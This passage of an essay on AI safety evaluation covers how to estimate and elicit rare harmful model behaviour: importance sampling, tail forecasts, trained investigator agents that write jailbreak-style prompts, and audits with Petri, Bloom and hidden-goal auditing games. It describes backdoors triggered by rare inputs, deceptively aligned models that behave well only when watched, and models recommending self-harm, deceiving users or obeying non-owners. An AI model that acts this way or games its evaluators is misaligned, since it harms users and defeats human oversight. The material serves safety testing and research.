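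Across all three kinds of behaviour, the forecast of the highest probability of choosing the bad option was off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the log-normal fit. On questions where no system prompt in the sample had made the bad option the more likely choice, the advantage was smaller, with errors of 14 and 18 points respectively. Testers most need a forecast in these cases, because the model has passed every test. A model may also behave differently in a real job than on a multiple-choice question.

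None of the experiments extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000. Going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones would require extrapolating by a factor of a million.

### Measuring elicitation probabilities with fewer samples

Angell and colleagues replace the fixed sentence with a direct estimate of how often the model gives any harmful answer. They use *importance sampling*, which draws from a distribution where the rare event is common and then corrects for the change. First they make an unsafe copy of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations that pushes it away from refusing. They sample answers from the copy and give each harmful answer x the weight

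(probability of x under the original model) / (probability of x under the unsafe copy).

Harmless answers count as zero, and the average over all the samples estimates p. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer 1 time in 10,000 and the copy does so half the time. If the ratio is the same for every harmful answer, each one has a weight of 0.0002. Of 500 samples from the copy, about 250 will be harmful, so the average is about 250 × 0.0002/500 = 0.0001, which matches the original model's rate. Sampling the original model directly 500 times would probably produce no harmful answers.

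This method's estimates matched those from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's weights, and its estimate will usually be too low if the unsafe copy rarely gives the particular harmful answers that the original would give.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) avoid the unsafe copy in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. Their method generates many answers to one prompt in parallel, and periodically duplicates those that look likeliest to turn harmful and drops some of the others. Suppose 100 half-written answers each have a weight of 0.01, and only one looks like it might turn harmful. The method replaces that answer with 50 duplicates weighted 0.0002 each, and keeps 50 of the other answers, now weighted 0.0198 each. It then continues all 100. Each duplicate that ends in a harmful answer adds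 0.0002 to the estimate. Poor guesses about which answers will turn harmful make the estimate noisier but don't bias it.

Estimates that take less compute also let Angell and colleagues measure how much a prompt's wording matters. The model Phi-4 had an elicitation probability of about 1 in a million for one question about spreading xenophobia, but one of 25 ordinary rewordings raised it to 19%. A tester who measures a single version of each question could therefore miss most of the danger.

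They also used estimates for a sample of 30% of 7,725 reworded questions to accurately predict the worst-query risk in the rest. But this was an easier test than the one by Jones and colleagues because the remaining set was only about 2.3 times as large as the sample. The split was also random, so both sets presumably contained rewordings of the same questions.

### Failures without near misses

Such forecasts assume that the test prompts and the real ones come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the real prompts shift, for instance because attackers adapt or users find new uses for a model.

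They also assume the tail is smooth. Suppose the top 1% of prompts have a p of 1 in a billion and the top 0.1% have a p of 1 in 100 million. Extending the line gives a p of about 1 in 100,000 for the worst of 10 million prompts. Now suppose that 1 prompt in 10 million contains a trigger that makes the model fail every time. A sample of 1,000 prompts has a 1 in 10,000 chance of including such a prompt. If it doesn't, the tester sees the same ten scores as before and makes the same forecast, which is now too low by a factor of 100,000. Fitting a different curve wouldn't help, because the trigger doesn't affect any of those scores.

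Many ordinary failures probably do have near misses. The xenophobia question shows that rewording can change p by many orders of magnitude, so a sample with one very dangerous wording is likely to contain several slightly dangerous ones. But a planted backdoor may have no near misses, and the same is true of a model that misbehaves only under one precise condition.

### Estimating a failure without finding it

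The usual defence against rare failures is *adversarial training*, which means training the model on failing inputs that a red team finds. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives several reasons why this may miss the worst inputs. Users may try things the red team never considered, and attackers may search with more resources. A model might also be *deceptively aligned*, with harmful goals but good behaviour whenever it suspects it is in training. UK AISI's *Probabilistic Methods*, a list of research problems, raises a similar concern about systems that misbehave only in the very rare cases where human supervision will fail.

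Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that keeps checking whether it is 2032 and misbehaves only if it is. A red team could change the dates on some newspaper articles, but a capable model might notice other details that don't fit, such as the name of the president. Nobody knows who will be president in 2032, but the red team could write a program that fills in the name and other details at random, so that a tiny fraction of the articles would convince the model.

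Suppose three neurons check three of these details, each neuron responds to 1 in 10,000 random articles, and the model misbehaves only when all three respond. If they respond independently, this happens for 1 article in a trillion. Sampling would almost certainly never find one. A tester who can see inside the model could measure how often each neuron responds, work out that the model would misbehave if all three did, and multiply the three probabilities. The Alignment Research Center describes a similar case with 20 features, each active 1% of the time, which gives a probability of 10^(−40).

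A rough estimate could be enough to expose a deceptive model. Catastrophic actions are usually complicated, so a harmless model would almost never take one by accident. But a deceptive model would take one deliberately whenever it wrongly concluded that it was no longer being watched. The tester would therefore only have to distinguish a small probability from a vastly smaller one.

This approach could also make very broad test distributions useful. Finding a failure by sampling from one may take more tests than anyone could run, but an estimator that doesn't have to find an example would avoid this problem. The distribution still has to give the dangerous input some probability. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that its estimate would miss the danger if a model failed only on inputs that the red team's program can't produce. The tester also needs a program that recognizes a catastrophe,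 which nobody yet knows how to build reliably.

#### When independence fails

Multiplying probabilities relies on what the organization calls a *presumption of independence*, which means treating quantities as unrelated unless there is a reason to think otherwise. In one of its examples, a logical formula has three conditions, and a random assignment of true and false satisfies each with probability 7/8. Multiplying gives a 67% chance of satisfying all three, but the true figure is 62.5% because the conditions share variables.

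The error can be much larger. Suppose one layer of a network computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the next layer computes it again and checks whether the two results agree. They always do, but an estimator that works through one layer at a time and treats the complicated function as a coin flip will put the chance at 50%.

The probability of a failure can sometimes be estimated without finding an example, but the estimate can be wrong. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that nobody can feasibly find an input with a given 256-bit hash, but treating the hash as random gives a probability of 2^(−256). This estimate would be far too low for the hashed trigger described earlier. The attacker chose the stored hash to match a 128-bit trigger, so a random 128-bit string has a 2^(−128) chance of matching it.

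Training also selects a model's weights, so treating them as random could be equally misleading. The Alignment Research Center hopes to correct for this by using information about how training produced the weights. It aims to use enough of the information available during training to notice when a model might deliberately cause a catastrophe. It doesn't expect to estimate every probability accurately, since that is at least as hard as solving NP-complete problems.

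### Tests on small transformers

Wu and Hilton tested several estimators on transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, with only one, two or four layers. They used a harmless stand-in for failure, in which the model's top prediction for the next token was one particular token. Inputs came from eight simple distributions, such as random hexadecimal characters or random Spanish tokens. The researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs per distribution to find the true probabilities, and picked target tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimator could use only 65,536 runs, too few for random sampling to be likely to find even one example.

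Two of the methods used importance sampling on the inputs. One sampled input tokens more often the more they tended to raise the target's score. The other took a random walk through the inputs, replacing one token at a time and favouring replacements that looked likely to raise the score. Both then reweighted the results. Like a red team, both methods have the difficulty of needing to find at least one input that produces the target.

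The alternative, *activation extrapolation*, works without finding an input that produces the target output. The best version runs the model on random inputs and records its internal activations just before the output. It splits each set of activations into two parts, chosen so that they are uncorrelated across the sample, and combines every first part with every second part. With 65,536 inputs, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial combinations. The estimate is the fraction of these that would produce the target. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

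Both importance sampling methods did better than activation extrapolation, which did better than random sampling. The random walk worked best on the larger models, probably because they respond more to combinations of tokens.

This ranking depends on how you score the estimates. Wu and Hilton's scoring formula doesn't work for estimates of zero, so they first adjusted each method's results using the true probabilities, which a real tester wouldn't know. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without this adjustment. Importance sampling often found no examples for the rarest tokens and returned zero, while activation extrapolation tended to overestimate.

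Parulekar and Liu also introduced a method that works in stages, like the one Eshra and colleagues used to study extremely long answers, but searches among activations instead of prompts. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, this method did better than activation extrapolation on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well on the two-layer one. When underestimates were penalized much more, activation extrapolation did better because its estimates were usually too high. A tester looking for catastrophic failures might well prefer it for that reason, despite some false alarms. Both methods can also count activations that no real input would produce.

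### Beating random sampling

In 2025, the Alignment Research Center adopted a narrower goal, which its *Competing with sampling* describes as outperforming random sampling at understanding a network's outputs. The center looks for *mechanistic* estimators, which work from the network's weights and never assume that unexamined inputs behave like examined ones. Jones and colleagues' forecasts are not mechanistic in this sense, because they assume that the unseen part of the tail continues the pattern of the visible part.

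Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, did this for simple networks with random weights. Their algorithm starts with a bell-curve distribution of inputs and calculates how each layer changes it, without running the network on any input. It tracks the averages of the neurons' values and, in more detailed versions, how those values vary together and how far they depart from a bell curve.

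For networks with 256 neurons per layer and four hidden layers, the best versions of the algorithm were about 10 to 100 times as efficient as sampling. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. The algorithm was especially good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 random samples, it estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. A sample of 5,695 would have about a 1% chance of containing any such event.

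These networks were untrained and contained no hidden behaviour, so the result doesn't show that the algorithm could find a dangerous condition in a chatbot. Wu and colleagues suggest separating a trained network's weights into a structured part, selected by training, and a random part, but leave this to future work. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account of the programme, proposes recording the structure as training adds it. It also says that the researchers don't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example. The Center has launched a public contest to improve the estimates for random networks.

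Another obstacle is that no formula describes what people type into a chatbot, such as how often they ask for homework help or relationship advice. The Mike's-Eye account proposes learning this distribution from samples, while still analysing the model's weights to estimate how likely it is to fail. It treats the two differently because training may have shaped the weights to look good to a tester, or even to fool one, whereas nothing has shaped people's questions in that way. The organization has so far spent very little time on this part of the plan.

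## What does adversarial search find that natural sampling misses?

Methods for estimating a failure's probability without finding an example have so far worked only on small or untrained networks. If a chatbot failure is too rare to appear in a sample of real use, a tester who is worried about it usually has to search for an input that causes it.

A sample of real use draws every input from the same distribution D(x). A red team chooses each input after seeing what happened with the earlier ones, so its t-th input comes from

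Pₜ(x | the first t − 1 inputs and their results),

which shifts towards whatever has come closest to causing a failure. Coverage-guided fuzzers adapt in the same way, and Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma's sampler also fits its questions to the algorithm it is testing. Adapting makes failures easier to find, but the share of attempts that succeed then depends on the searchers' skill as well as on the system.

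### Searching among ordinary inputs

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind made an early measurement of how much adversarial search helps. They tested agents that had learned by trial and error in two simulated worlds. In one, the agent drove a car around randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. In the other, the agent had to keep a human-like body standing from a random starting posture and failed if it fell over.

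These are the median numbers of attempts needed to find one failure, over five agents of each kind:

| | Driving | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Learned adversary | 5 | 33 |
| Median saving | 198-fold | 3,100-fold |

The standing agents had trained on fewer than 300,000 attempts. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 330,000 random tests of the median agent, more than the number of attempts it trained on, for a 95% chance of seeing it fall at least once. After 10,000 random tests, the tester would still have a 91% chance of having seen no falls.

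The adversary uses a network that predicts how likely the agent is to fail from a given starting condition. The finished agent fails too rarely to provide enough training examples, so Uesato and colleagues trained the predictor on records of earlier versions of the agent, which failed more often. The adversary draws many starting conditions from the usual distribution, runs the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the agent fails. This works even if the predictor is badly wrong about how often the finished agent fails, as long as it ranks the starting conditions roughly in the right order.

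This adversary only filters inputs from the distribution that random testing uses, so random testing would eventually find the same failures. The adversary saves computation by running the agent less often, since drawing and scoring a posture takes much less computation than simulating a fall. It would still be very unlikely to find a posture that comes up once in 10^20 draws.

The method also assumes that the finished agent fails in much the same situations as its earlier versions. Uesato and colleagues tried a simpler adversary that repeated the starting conditions that had caused failures in training. This often worked much better than random testing, but one agent trained to stand had learned to handle all of those conditions and still fell when started from others. OpenAI's old extremism prompts similarly stopped working.

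#### From one failure to a failure rate

Importance sampling, the reweighting method from the previous section, can still turn an adversary's successes into an estimate of the failure rate. Uesato and colleagues draw starting conditions from the usual distribution and run each one with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted risk. They prove that this gives the least noisy estimate when the predicted risks are correct.

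Suppose 1% of postures are hard, and the agent falls 1% of the time from those and never from the rest. The true failure rate is then 1 in 10,000. If the predictor puts the risk at 1% for hard postures and one in a million for easy ones, the tester runs hard postures with probability 0.1 and easy ones with probability 0.001. About half of the runs then start from a hard posture, so the agent falls about once in 200 runs. Each fall counts as 0.02 of a fall, so the estimated failure rate is 0.02/200, or 1 in 10,000, which matches the true rate.

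To get within a factor of three of the true failure rate with 95% confidence, this method needed 750 runs for driving, compared with 11,000 for random testing. For standing, it needed 15,000 instead of 510,000. These reductions, roughly 15-fold and 34-fold, are far smaller than those for finding a single failure. Estimating the rate takes more runs because the search has to cover every kind of failure instead of finding just one weakness. If it misses one kind, the estimate will usually be too low.

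The estimates also helped to choose between agents. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of a standing agent. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it couldn't identify the safest of those. The guided search quickly eliminated the weak versions and selected one that was more than three times as reliable.

In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri blend the predictions of a small language model, Qwen 3 4B, with those of a less safe variant. This is similar to how Uesato and colleagues learned from agents that made more mistakes.

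### Training a model to write the prompts

A computer can draw millions of random postures, but random strings of words are nearly all nonsense. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a language model to write the test prompts. This *investigator* is given a target, either an exact sentence or a description of a behaviour, and writes a prompt meant to make another model produce it. In most experiments, both models were versions of Llama-3.1 8B, a small open model.

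The training has three stages:

1. Run the model under test on a large number of ordinary prompts. Then train the investigator on the results in reverse, so that it learns to guess the prompt from the answer.
2. Have the investigator write several prompts for each target, check which ones make the target more probable, and train it to prefer those.
3. Repeat the second stage with a penalty for prompts that the investigator would already have written in earlier rounds.

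The reversal in stage 1 lets the investigator practice with little compute, because running the model once on a prompt to get an answer is easier than searching for a prompt that produces a given answer. Stage 3 is meant to add variety, because the investigator tended to rely on one strategy, such as telling the model to repeat the target sentence.

Li and colleagues gave the investigator 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests. It succeeded on 42% of them after stage 1 and 98% after stage 2. Stage 3 kept the overall rate at 98% and made the prompts much more varied. The investigator also got the model to produce, word for word, 98.8% of 574 sentences that no chatbot should write, such as threats. Li and colleagues warn that the grader for the harmful requests wrongly counts some answers as successes.

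The prompts worked best on the model that the investigator had trained against. When Li and colleagues tried them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the prompts succeeded on 26% of the harmful requests. When stage 1 used synthetic conversations instead of real ones from WildChat, the public collection of chats, the rate fell to 0% for Claude but stayed at 100% for Llama-3.1 8B. WildChat may contain attacks that people wrote, and the investigator probably learned some of them. If so, the real conversations helped partly because some of the people in them were already searching for failures.

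#### Where the search made little difference

Li and colleagues also tried to make the model endorse 3,600 false claims based on common misconceptions. The investigator succeeded on 81.7% of these after stage 1 and 85.2% after all three stages. When the targets were signs of mental disorders from a psychiatric manual, the rates were 75.5% and 80.7%. The stage 1 prompts, which resembled the usual lead-in to such an answer, therefore worked almost as well as optimized ones. The later stages helped much more with harmful requests, presumably because developers train models to refuse them.

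One of the prompts, which anybody might write, asked which sights and sounds matadors use to provoke a bull, and the model's reply included the myth that the colour of the cape matters. Another prompt was in the voice of someone turning into a vampire, and the model played along. Li and colleagues count this as getting the model to claim that vampire bites turn people into vampires, but the reply looks more like fiction than a false belief.

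#### How natural are the prompts?

In theory, an investigator could write exactly the prompts that would cause a failure in ordinary use. Suppose you sampled prompts from a language model for as long as you liked, kept only those that led to the target answer y, and trained the investigator to imitate them. It would then write each prompt x with a probability proportional to

p(x) · p(y | x),

where p(x) is how probable the prompt is as a piece of text and p(y | x) is the chance that it produces y. Li and colleagues show that their training aims at this distribution if it gives equal weight to success, variety and fluency.

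In their experiment on web text, however, variety had a weight of 0.6 and fluency only 0.1. With those weights, the same formula gives an ideal investigator that writes x with a probability proportional to

p(x)^(1/6) · p(y | x)^(5/3).

A prompt that is a million times less probable than another is then penalized by only a factor of ten. Such an investigator writes readable prompts but only mildly favors those that people are likely to send.

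### A lower bound on rare behaviour

In stage 2, the investigator has to learn which of two prompts is better. This is easy if the target is an exact sentence, because the tester can calculate the sentence's probability. But a behaviour such as encouraging self-harm can take countless forms, so the tester has to sample answers and grade them. If one prompt has an elicitation probability of 1 in a billion and another 1 in 10 million, a few hundred answers to each will almost certainly all be harmless, so the investigator can't learn which prompt is better.

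Transluce, a non-profit research lab where several of Li's co-authors work, developed the *propensity bound* to solve this problem. Schwettmann explains in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* that the bound provides a smoother reward by taking answers from a separate *proposal model*, which shows the behaviour more readily than the model under test.

*Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) gives the formula. For a prompt x, draw an answer y from the proposal model and calculate

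λ · S(x, y) + log p(y | x) − log q(y | x),

where p(y | x) and q(y | x) are the answer's probabilities under the model being tested and the proposal model, S is the grader's score, and λ sets how much the score counts. An answer earns a high reward if it shows the behaviour clearly and the model under test could plausibly have given it.

The average of this reward is a lower bound because the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms:

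log Σ p(y | x) · e^(λS) ≥ Σ q(y | x) · [λS + log p(y | x) − log q(y | x)].

Suppose S is 0 for answers that fully show the behaviour, and λS is very negative for all other answers. Then e^(λS) is 1 for answers that show the behaviour and nearly 0 for the rest, so the left side is the logarithm of the prompt's elicitation probability.

For example, suppose a model has only two harmful answers to a prompt and gives each with a probability of 1 in a million, so the elicitation probability is 2 in a million. A proposal model that gives each answer half the time produces a bound of exactly 2 in a million. If it gives one answer 90% of the time and the other 10%, the bound drops to about 1.4 in a million. If it always gives the same one, the bound is 1 in a million.

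Importance sampling averages the ratios p/q, and a few large ratios can dominate the average. Averaging their logarithms gives a steadier signal but tends to underestimate the elicitation probability. The signal resembles the credit a fuzzer gets for each correct byte. The two prompts with elicitation probabilities of 1 in a billion and 1 in 10 million would now differ in reward by about 4.6 if the proposal model suited both equally well, even though the model under test never produced the behaviour in a sampled answer.

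A high bound is evidence of danger if the grader is right. But the method can't certify that a prompt is safe, because a low bound may mean only that the proposal model gives harmful answers that the other model would never give.

According to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, Transluce used the bound to train agents that write realistic prompts for Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models, and found that some of the models encouraged self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming messages. In Schwettmann's example, the agent wrote as an anxious and depressed user asking what to do, and Qwen recommended a specific form of self-injury. Schwettmann adds that these methods don't show how likely such situations are in the real world. To find out, testers need real user data or realistic simulations of users.

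#### Strange answers to ordinary messages

Newer models have similar failures. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six open models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Nemotron 3 Ultra. Each needs only one user message. The researchers found them with one method that uses the model's internals to evolve prompts towards a behaviour and another that generates and tests prompts in bulk.

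Some of the messages look ordinary. A user tired from scrubbing the kitchen floor asked for a good grout cleaner, and the model Inkling added a sexual advance to its cleaning tips. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered in Russian when asked a question in English about an overcrowded lifeboat. A seriously ill user asked how to relieve their family of medical costs, and a Qwen model recommended suicide before listing a crisis line.

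When Chowdhury and colleagues sampled many more answers to these prompts, the behaviours appeared in anywhere from 1% to nearly all of the answers. At these rates, a tester who had the right prompt would see the failure within a few hundred tries, so the hard part is finding the prompt.

Suppose one message in 100 million fits such a pattern, and the model misbehaves in 1% of its answers to those messages. A sample of a million conversations would almost certainly miss the failure, but it would occur about once every four days on a service that handles 2.5 billion messages a day. Search is most useful for failures like this, which are too rare to show up in a sample but common enough to happen in use.

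Grader errors also matter much more in search than in sampling. A random sample will contain only a few false alarms, but a search rewarded for flagged answers may find a kind of answer that the grader wrongly flags and produce almost nothing else. An early version of Chowdhury and colleagues' self-harm grader counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful. They had people check the search results and revised the grading rules until the grader's judgments consistently matched those of the people checking.

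### Auditing whole conversations

Single messages can't reveal behaviour that develops over a long conversation or while a model is using tools. Petri, a tool from Anthropic, generates artificial multi-turn conversations to look for deception, help with misuse, attempts to undermine oversight and other serious problems. Anthropic's Bloom generates scenarios for one chosen behaviour at a time. Its developers used it to compare 16 models on four behaviours, including self-preservation and sabotage when instructed. They report an *elicitation rate*, the share of runs in which the behaviour scores at least 7 out of 10. Another model wrote the scenarios, so this rate shouldn't be read as a failure rate in real use.

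Normally, nobody knows how many failures an audit has missed. *Auditing games* avoid this problem by using a model that researchers have trained to have a hidden goal. In one such game, described in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an investigator agent could chat with the model, analyse data and examine the model's internals. It found the goal 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its early guesses. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

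If the agents' attempts were independent, at least one of four would succeed 43% of the time. Many agents together did no better than that, so they probably tended to miss the same things, or the right answer got lost when their findings were combined. The audit missed a planted goal more than half the time, so finding nothing with agents like these would be weak evidence that a model has no hidden goal.

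People still do this kind of search too. Shapira's *Agents of Chaos* describes how twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had email accounts, files and the ability to run commands. Some of the interactions were friendly and others were attacks. The eleven resulting case studies include agents obeying people who weren't their owners.

### Can enough searching make any model fail?

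With enough optimization, a searcher can probably make almost any language model say almost anything. Li and colleagues' 98.8% success rate at eliciting exact sentences is some evidence of this. If every model has prompts like these, finding one doesn't distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one. Telling a model to repeat a threat, for example, shows little about whether it would ever threaten anyone.

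Irving, Bloom and Korbak (2025), in *Eliciting bad contexts*, consider a different kind of failure, in which an agent behaves well in one context but in some sense "knows" of a related context where it would insert a backdoor into code or lie. They want a method that takes the first context and produces the second, so that testers can see the bad behaviour before it happens. The task is easy to state (find a string that makes the model do something bad), but they think it is hard to do in a way that will keep working for very strong models.

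They accept that a model vulnerable to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around its safety training, may always have contexts that produce bad outputs. But some bad contexts aren't jailbreaks. For example, a model might misbehave when it comes across an unguarded password, without anyone pushing it to. A sample of ordinary inputs could miss this because they may rarely lead the model into that situation, but the misbehaviour would still be informative about the model.

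There is no agreed way to draw this line. A tester could count only prompts that are reasonably probable in ordinary use. This would rule out gibberish, but also the newspaper articles from 2032 that trigger Hilton's imaginary model, because nobody can send a real one yet. Or the tester could count only prompts that don't ask for the bad behaviour. This would include the question about grout cleaner and exclude "repeat after me", but a model that gave weapon-making instructions to anyone who asked would wrongly pass.

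The same dispute arises over tests in which a model deceives its users or breaks the law under pressure. A commenter on *Apollo Research did not find any instances of egregious misalignment in Claude* argues that in a well-known insider-trading example, the model may infer that the people involved really want it to break the law and hide the evidence. Other failures tend to require long conversations with extremely distressed users, where it is hard to tell role-play from reality. The commenter doubts that anyone knows how often such contexts arise naturally.

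This is a fair objection to treating the results as failure rates, but even rare contexts matter for a service as large as ChatGPT. Anthropic's researchers suggest two more practical checks on an audit finding: whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in real use, and whether the model would act the same way outside a test. For their main case studies, they chose conversations in which the model didn't mention being evaluated, though they say this is far from enough to rule out evaluation awareness.

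### Natural and adversarial tests of the same models

Adversarial test results might have little to do with behaviour in ordinary conversations if the tests measured only how easily models give in to pressure. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each answer showed any behaviour it considered misaligned. They could compare these results with adversarial ones for the 11 models that also had published Petri scores.

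The two rankings had a correlation of 0.973, where 1 means an identical order, and agreed on 53 of the 55 pairs of models. If there were no ties, this means that moving one model two places would make the rankings identical. That is surprisingly close, given that one ranking came from a tool built to provoke serious misbehaviour and the other from mostly short chats from 2023 and 2024.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement between the WildChat and Petri results, and don't know which is right. WildChat may pick up a broad safety signal, if models that behave better in low-stakes situations also tend to behave better in high-stakes ones. A more cautious explanation is that Petri's overall score depends mostly on common faults, such as giving in too readily, making things up or following instructions badly. In that case, the agreement would show that both tests measure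 general quality, but it would be little evidence about rare, dangerous behaviour.

Some of the agreement could also come from the models' ages. Both sets of scores show a similar trend over time, and if newer models do better on nearly every test, any two tests will tend to rank them alike. Sheahan and Carroll also had to infer from release dates which models some points on a published Petri chart represented, and an OpenAI model judged OpenAI's own products. Using o3 as the judge instead hardly changed the order of the 15 models, but o3 is also from OpenAI.

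Testing each model on 10,000 WildChat prompts is unlikely to reveal any failure much rarer than 3 in 10,000. The results could predict rarer and more serious failures only indirectly, through common faults that tend to accompany them. Researchers could test this by comparing the WildChat ranking with Petri's scores for a single serious behaviour, such as undermining oversight. Agreement between the rankings among models released at about the same time would be good evidence for the broad safety signal.

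## Which test distribution best exposes dangerous behaviour?

A company can divide its tests between ordinary conversations and adversarial prompts. But running the model and grading its answers costs money, so each test from one source leaves less budget for the other.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose a tester draws each input from source P with probability w, and from other sources the rest of the time. The tests then come from a *mixture*,

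Q(x) = w · P(x) + (1 − w) · R(x),

where R stands for all the other sources. The second term is never negative, so Q(x) is at least w · P(x) for every input. Q therefore dominates P with c = 1/w, which means that

failure rate under P ≤ (failure rate under Q) / w.

Suppose P makes up 10% of Q, and 100,000 tests from Q produce no failures. By the rule of three, the failure rate under Q is at most 0.003%, so the rate under P is at most 0.03%. Running 10,000 tests from P alone would give the same bound, because about 10,000 of the original tests came from P. The other 90,000 tests don't tighten the bound for P, but they provide bounds for the other sources.

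Adding a source of tests only slightly weakens the bounds for existing sources. If all 100,000 tests come from real use, the bound for real use is 0.003%. Moving a tenth of them to a second source raises that bound to 0.0033% and gives the second source, which had no bound, one of 0.03%.

How much to give each source depends on how often people use the system in that way and how much harm a failure would do. Let hᵢ be the harm per day if every use of kind i failed. After N clean tests, the bounds limit the expected daily harm to

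Σ hᵢ · 3/(N · wᵢ), summed over all kinds of use.

This sum is smallest when each share wᵢ is proportional to the square root of hᵢ. For example, suppose a model handles a million chats and 10,000 agent tasks a day, and a failed task does 10,000 times as much harm as a failed chat. Then h is 1 million for chats and 100 million for tasks, so tasks should get ten times as many tests as chats. With 100,000 clean tests, the limit on daily harm is equivalent to about 3,600 failed chats. Sampling in proportion to use would assign only about 1,000 tests to agent tasks and give a limit of about 303,000, more than 80 times as high.

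If some tests fail, dividing the overall failure rate by w may greatly exaggerate the danger under P, because all the failures may have come from other sources. A tester should therefore record the source of each test.

The universal distribution is what you get by extending this mixture to every computable source, giving each source P a share of about 2^(−K(P)):

m(x) ≈ Σ 2^(−K(P)) · P(x), up to a constant factor.

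One source in the sum prints x every time. Its share is about 2^(−K(x)), so the mixture gives x at least about that much weight. The mixture can't give x much more, because m dominates it. Dominance by m guarantees a tester so little because including every source makes the shares tiny. A tester with a short list of sources that matter can give each one a share large enough for a meaningful bound.

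### Drawing dangerous inputs more often

A mixture can also include a source that the tester has designed to cause failures. Importance sampling, the reweighting method that Angell and colleagues applied to a model's answers, then recovers the failure rate in real use. If the tester draws N inputs x₁, …, x_N from Q, the estimate of the failure rate under P is

(1/N) · Σ f(xᵢ) · P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ),

where f(xᵢ) is 1 if the test failed and 0 if it passed.

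Suppose 1 in 1,000 conversations is about medicine doses, and a model makes a dangerous mistake in 1% of those and nowhere else. The overall failure rate is then 1 in 100,000. With 10,000 conversations from real use, the tester has only about a 10% chance of seeing any failures. If half of the 10,000 are about doses instead, the tester will see about 50 failures. To correct for this oversampling, the tester gives each failure a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated rate is 50 × 0.002/10,000, or 1 in 100,000.

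Now suppose the model also fails in 1 in 10,000 conversations about tax, which make up a tenth of real use. This doubles the true rate to 2 in 100,000. If the tester never samples a conversation about tax, the estimate stays at 1 in 100,000. It looks quite precise because it is based on 50 observed failures, and nothing in the results shows that it is too low.

If the other half of the tests follow real use, they include about 500 conversations about tax. About 95% of the time, none of these fails and the estimate is again half the true rate. The other 5% of the time, usually one fails, and its weight of about 2 raises the estimate to about 21 in 100,000, about ten times the true rate. The estimate is correct on average but rarely close to the true rate.

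If real use makes up a fixed share w of the mixture, no weight can exceed 1/w, which limits how much a single surprising failure can distort the estimate. When there are several separate regions of danger, *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) describes a mixture with one component for each region, centred on the most likely dangerous case there. This works only for regions the tester has found.

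### Accelerated tests of driverless cars

Engineers also use importance sampling to test driverless cars. American drivers crash about twice per million miles, so showing that a driverless car is as safe as a human driver can take hundreds of millions of miles of ordinary driving. To reduce the mileage needed, Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), trained the surrounding traffic to drive dangerously at chosen moments.

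In the simulation, the other cars normally behave like recorded human drivers. Every tenth of a second, each car either changes lane or picks one of 31 levels of acceleration or braking. When a crash is possible, the program identifies the car that poses the most danger, and a neural network sets the probability that this car makes a hostile move, such as cutting in. The rest keep driving naturally.

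The weight of a whole drive is the product of the ratios at each step:

weight = Π (natural probability of the move) / (probability of the move in the test).

If a cut-in has a natural probability of 1 in 10,000 and the test raises it to 1 in 10, a drive with one such cut-in has a weight of about 0.001, and a drive with two has a weight of about 0.000001. Changing every car's behaviour at every step would mean multiplying thousands of such ratios, and the weights would vary so much that the estimate would be useless. Feng and colleagues avoid this by changing behaviour only at critical moments. They also train the network only on those moments, skipping more than 99% of the steps.

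On 400-metre drives along a two-lane highway, the car crashed in about 1 in 6.3 million natural drives and about 1 in 310 drives through the hostile traffic. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed. Estimating the rate to within 30% took 190 million natural drives, compared with 91,000 hostile ones on average. Hostile traffic therefore made crashes about 20,000 times as frequent, but reduced the number of drives needed only about 2,100-fold. These figures imply about 30 crashes for the natural estimate and 290 for the weighted one, which needs more because a few crashes with large weights can dominate the total.

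Feng and colleagues then drove a real car around two test tracks while feeding it virtual traffic. They needed 156 drives on one track and 117 on the other. With natural traffic, they would have needed more than 20 million on each.

One of their unsuccessful designs shows how this kind of testing can mislead. The network learned only from the hostile moves it was currently choosing. The traffic caused more and more crashes as training went on, so a tester who judged it by the number of crashes would have preferred this design. But its estimate of the crash rate was too low, presumably because the network had concentrated on some ways of causing a crash and neglected others.

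Even the successful design estimates the crash rate in simulated traffic, which matches the real rate only if the simulation is realistic. The simulation covered road layouts and moving vehicles but left out weather, for example, so a crash that happens only in fog cannot appear in it, whatever the weights.

#### A driving test and a crash rate

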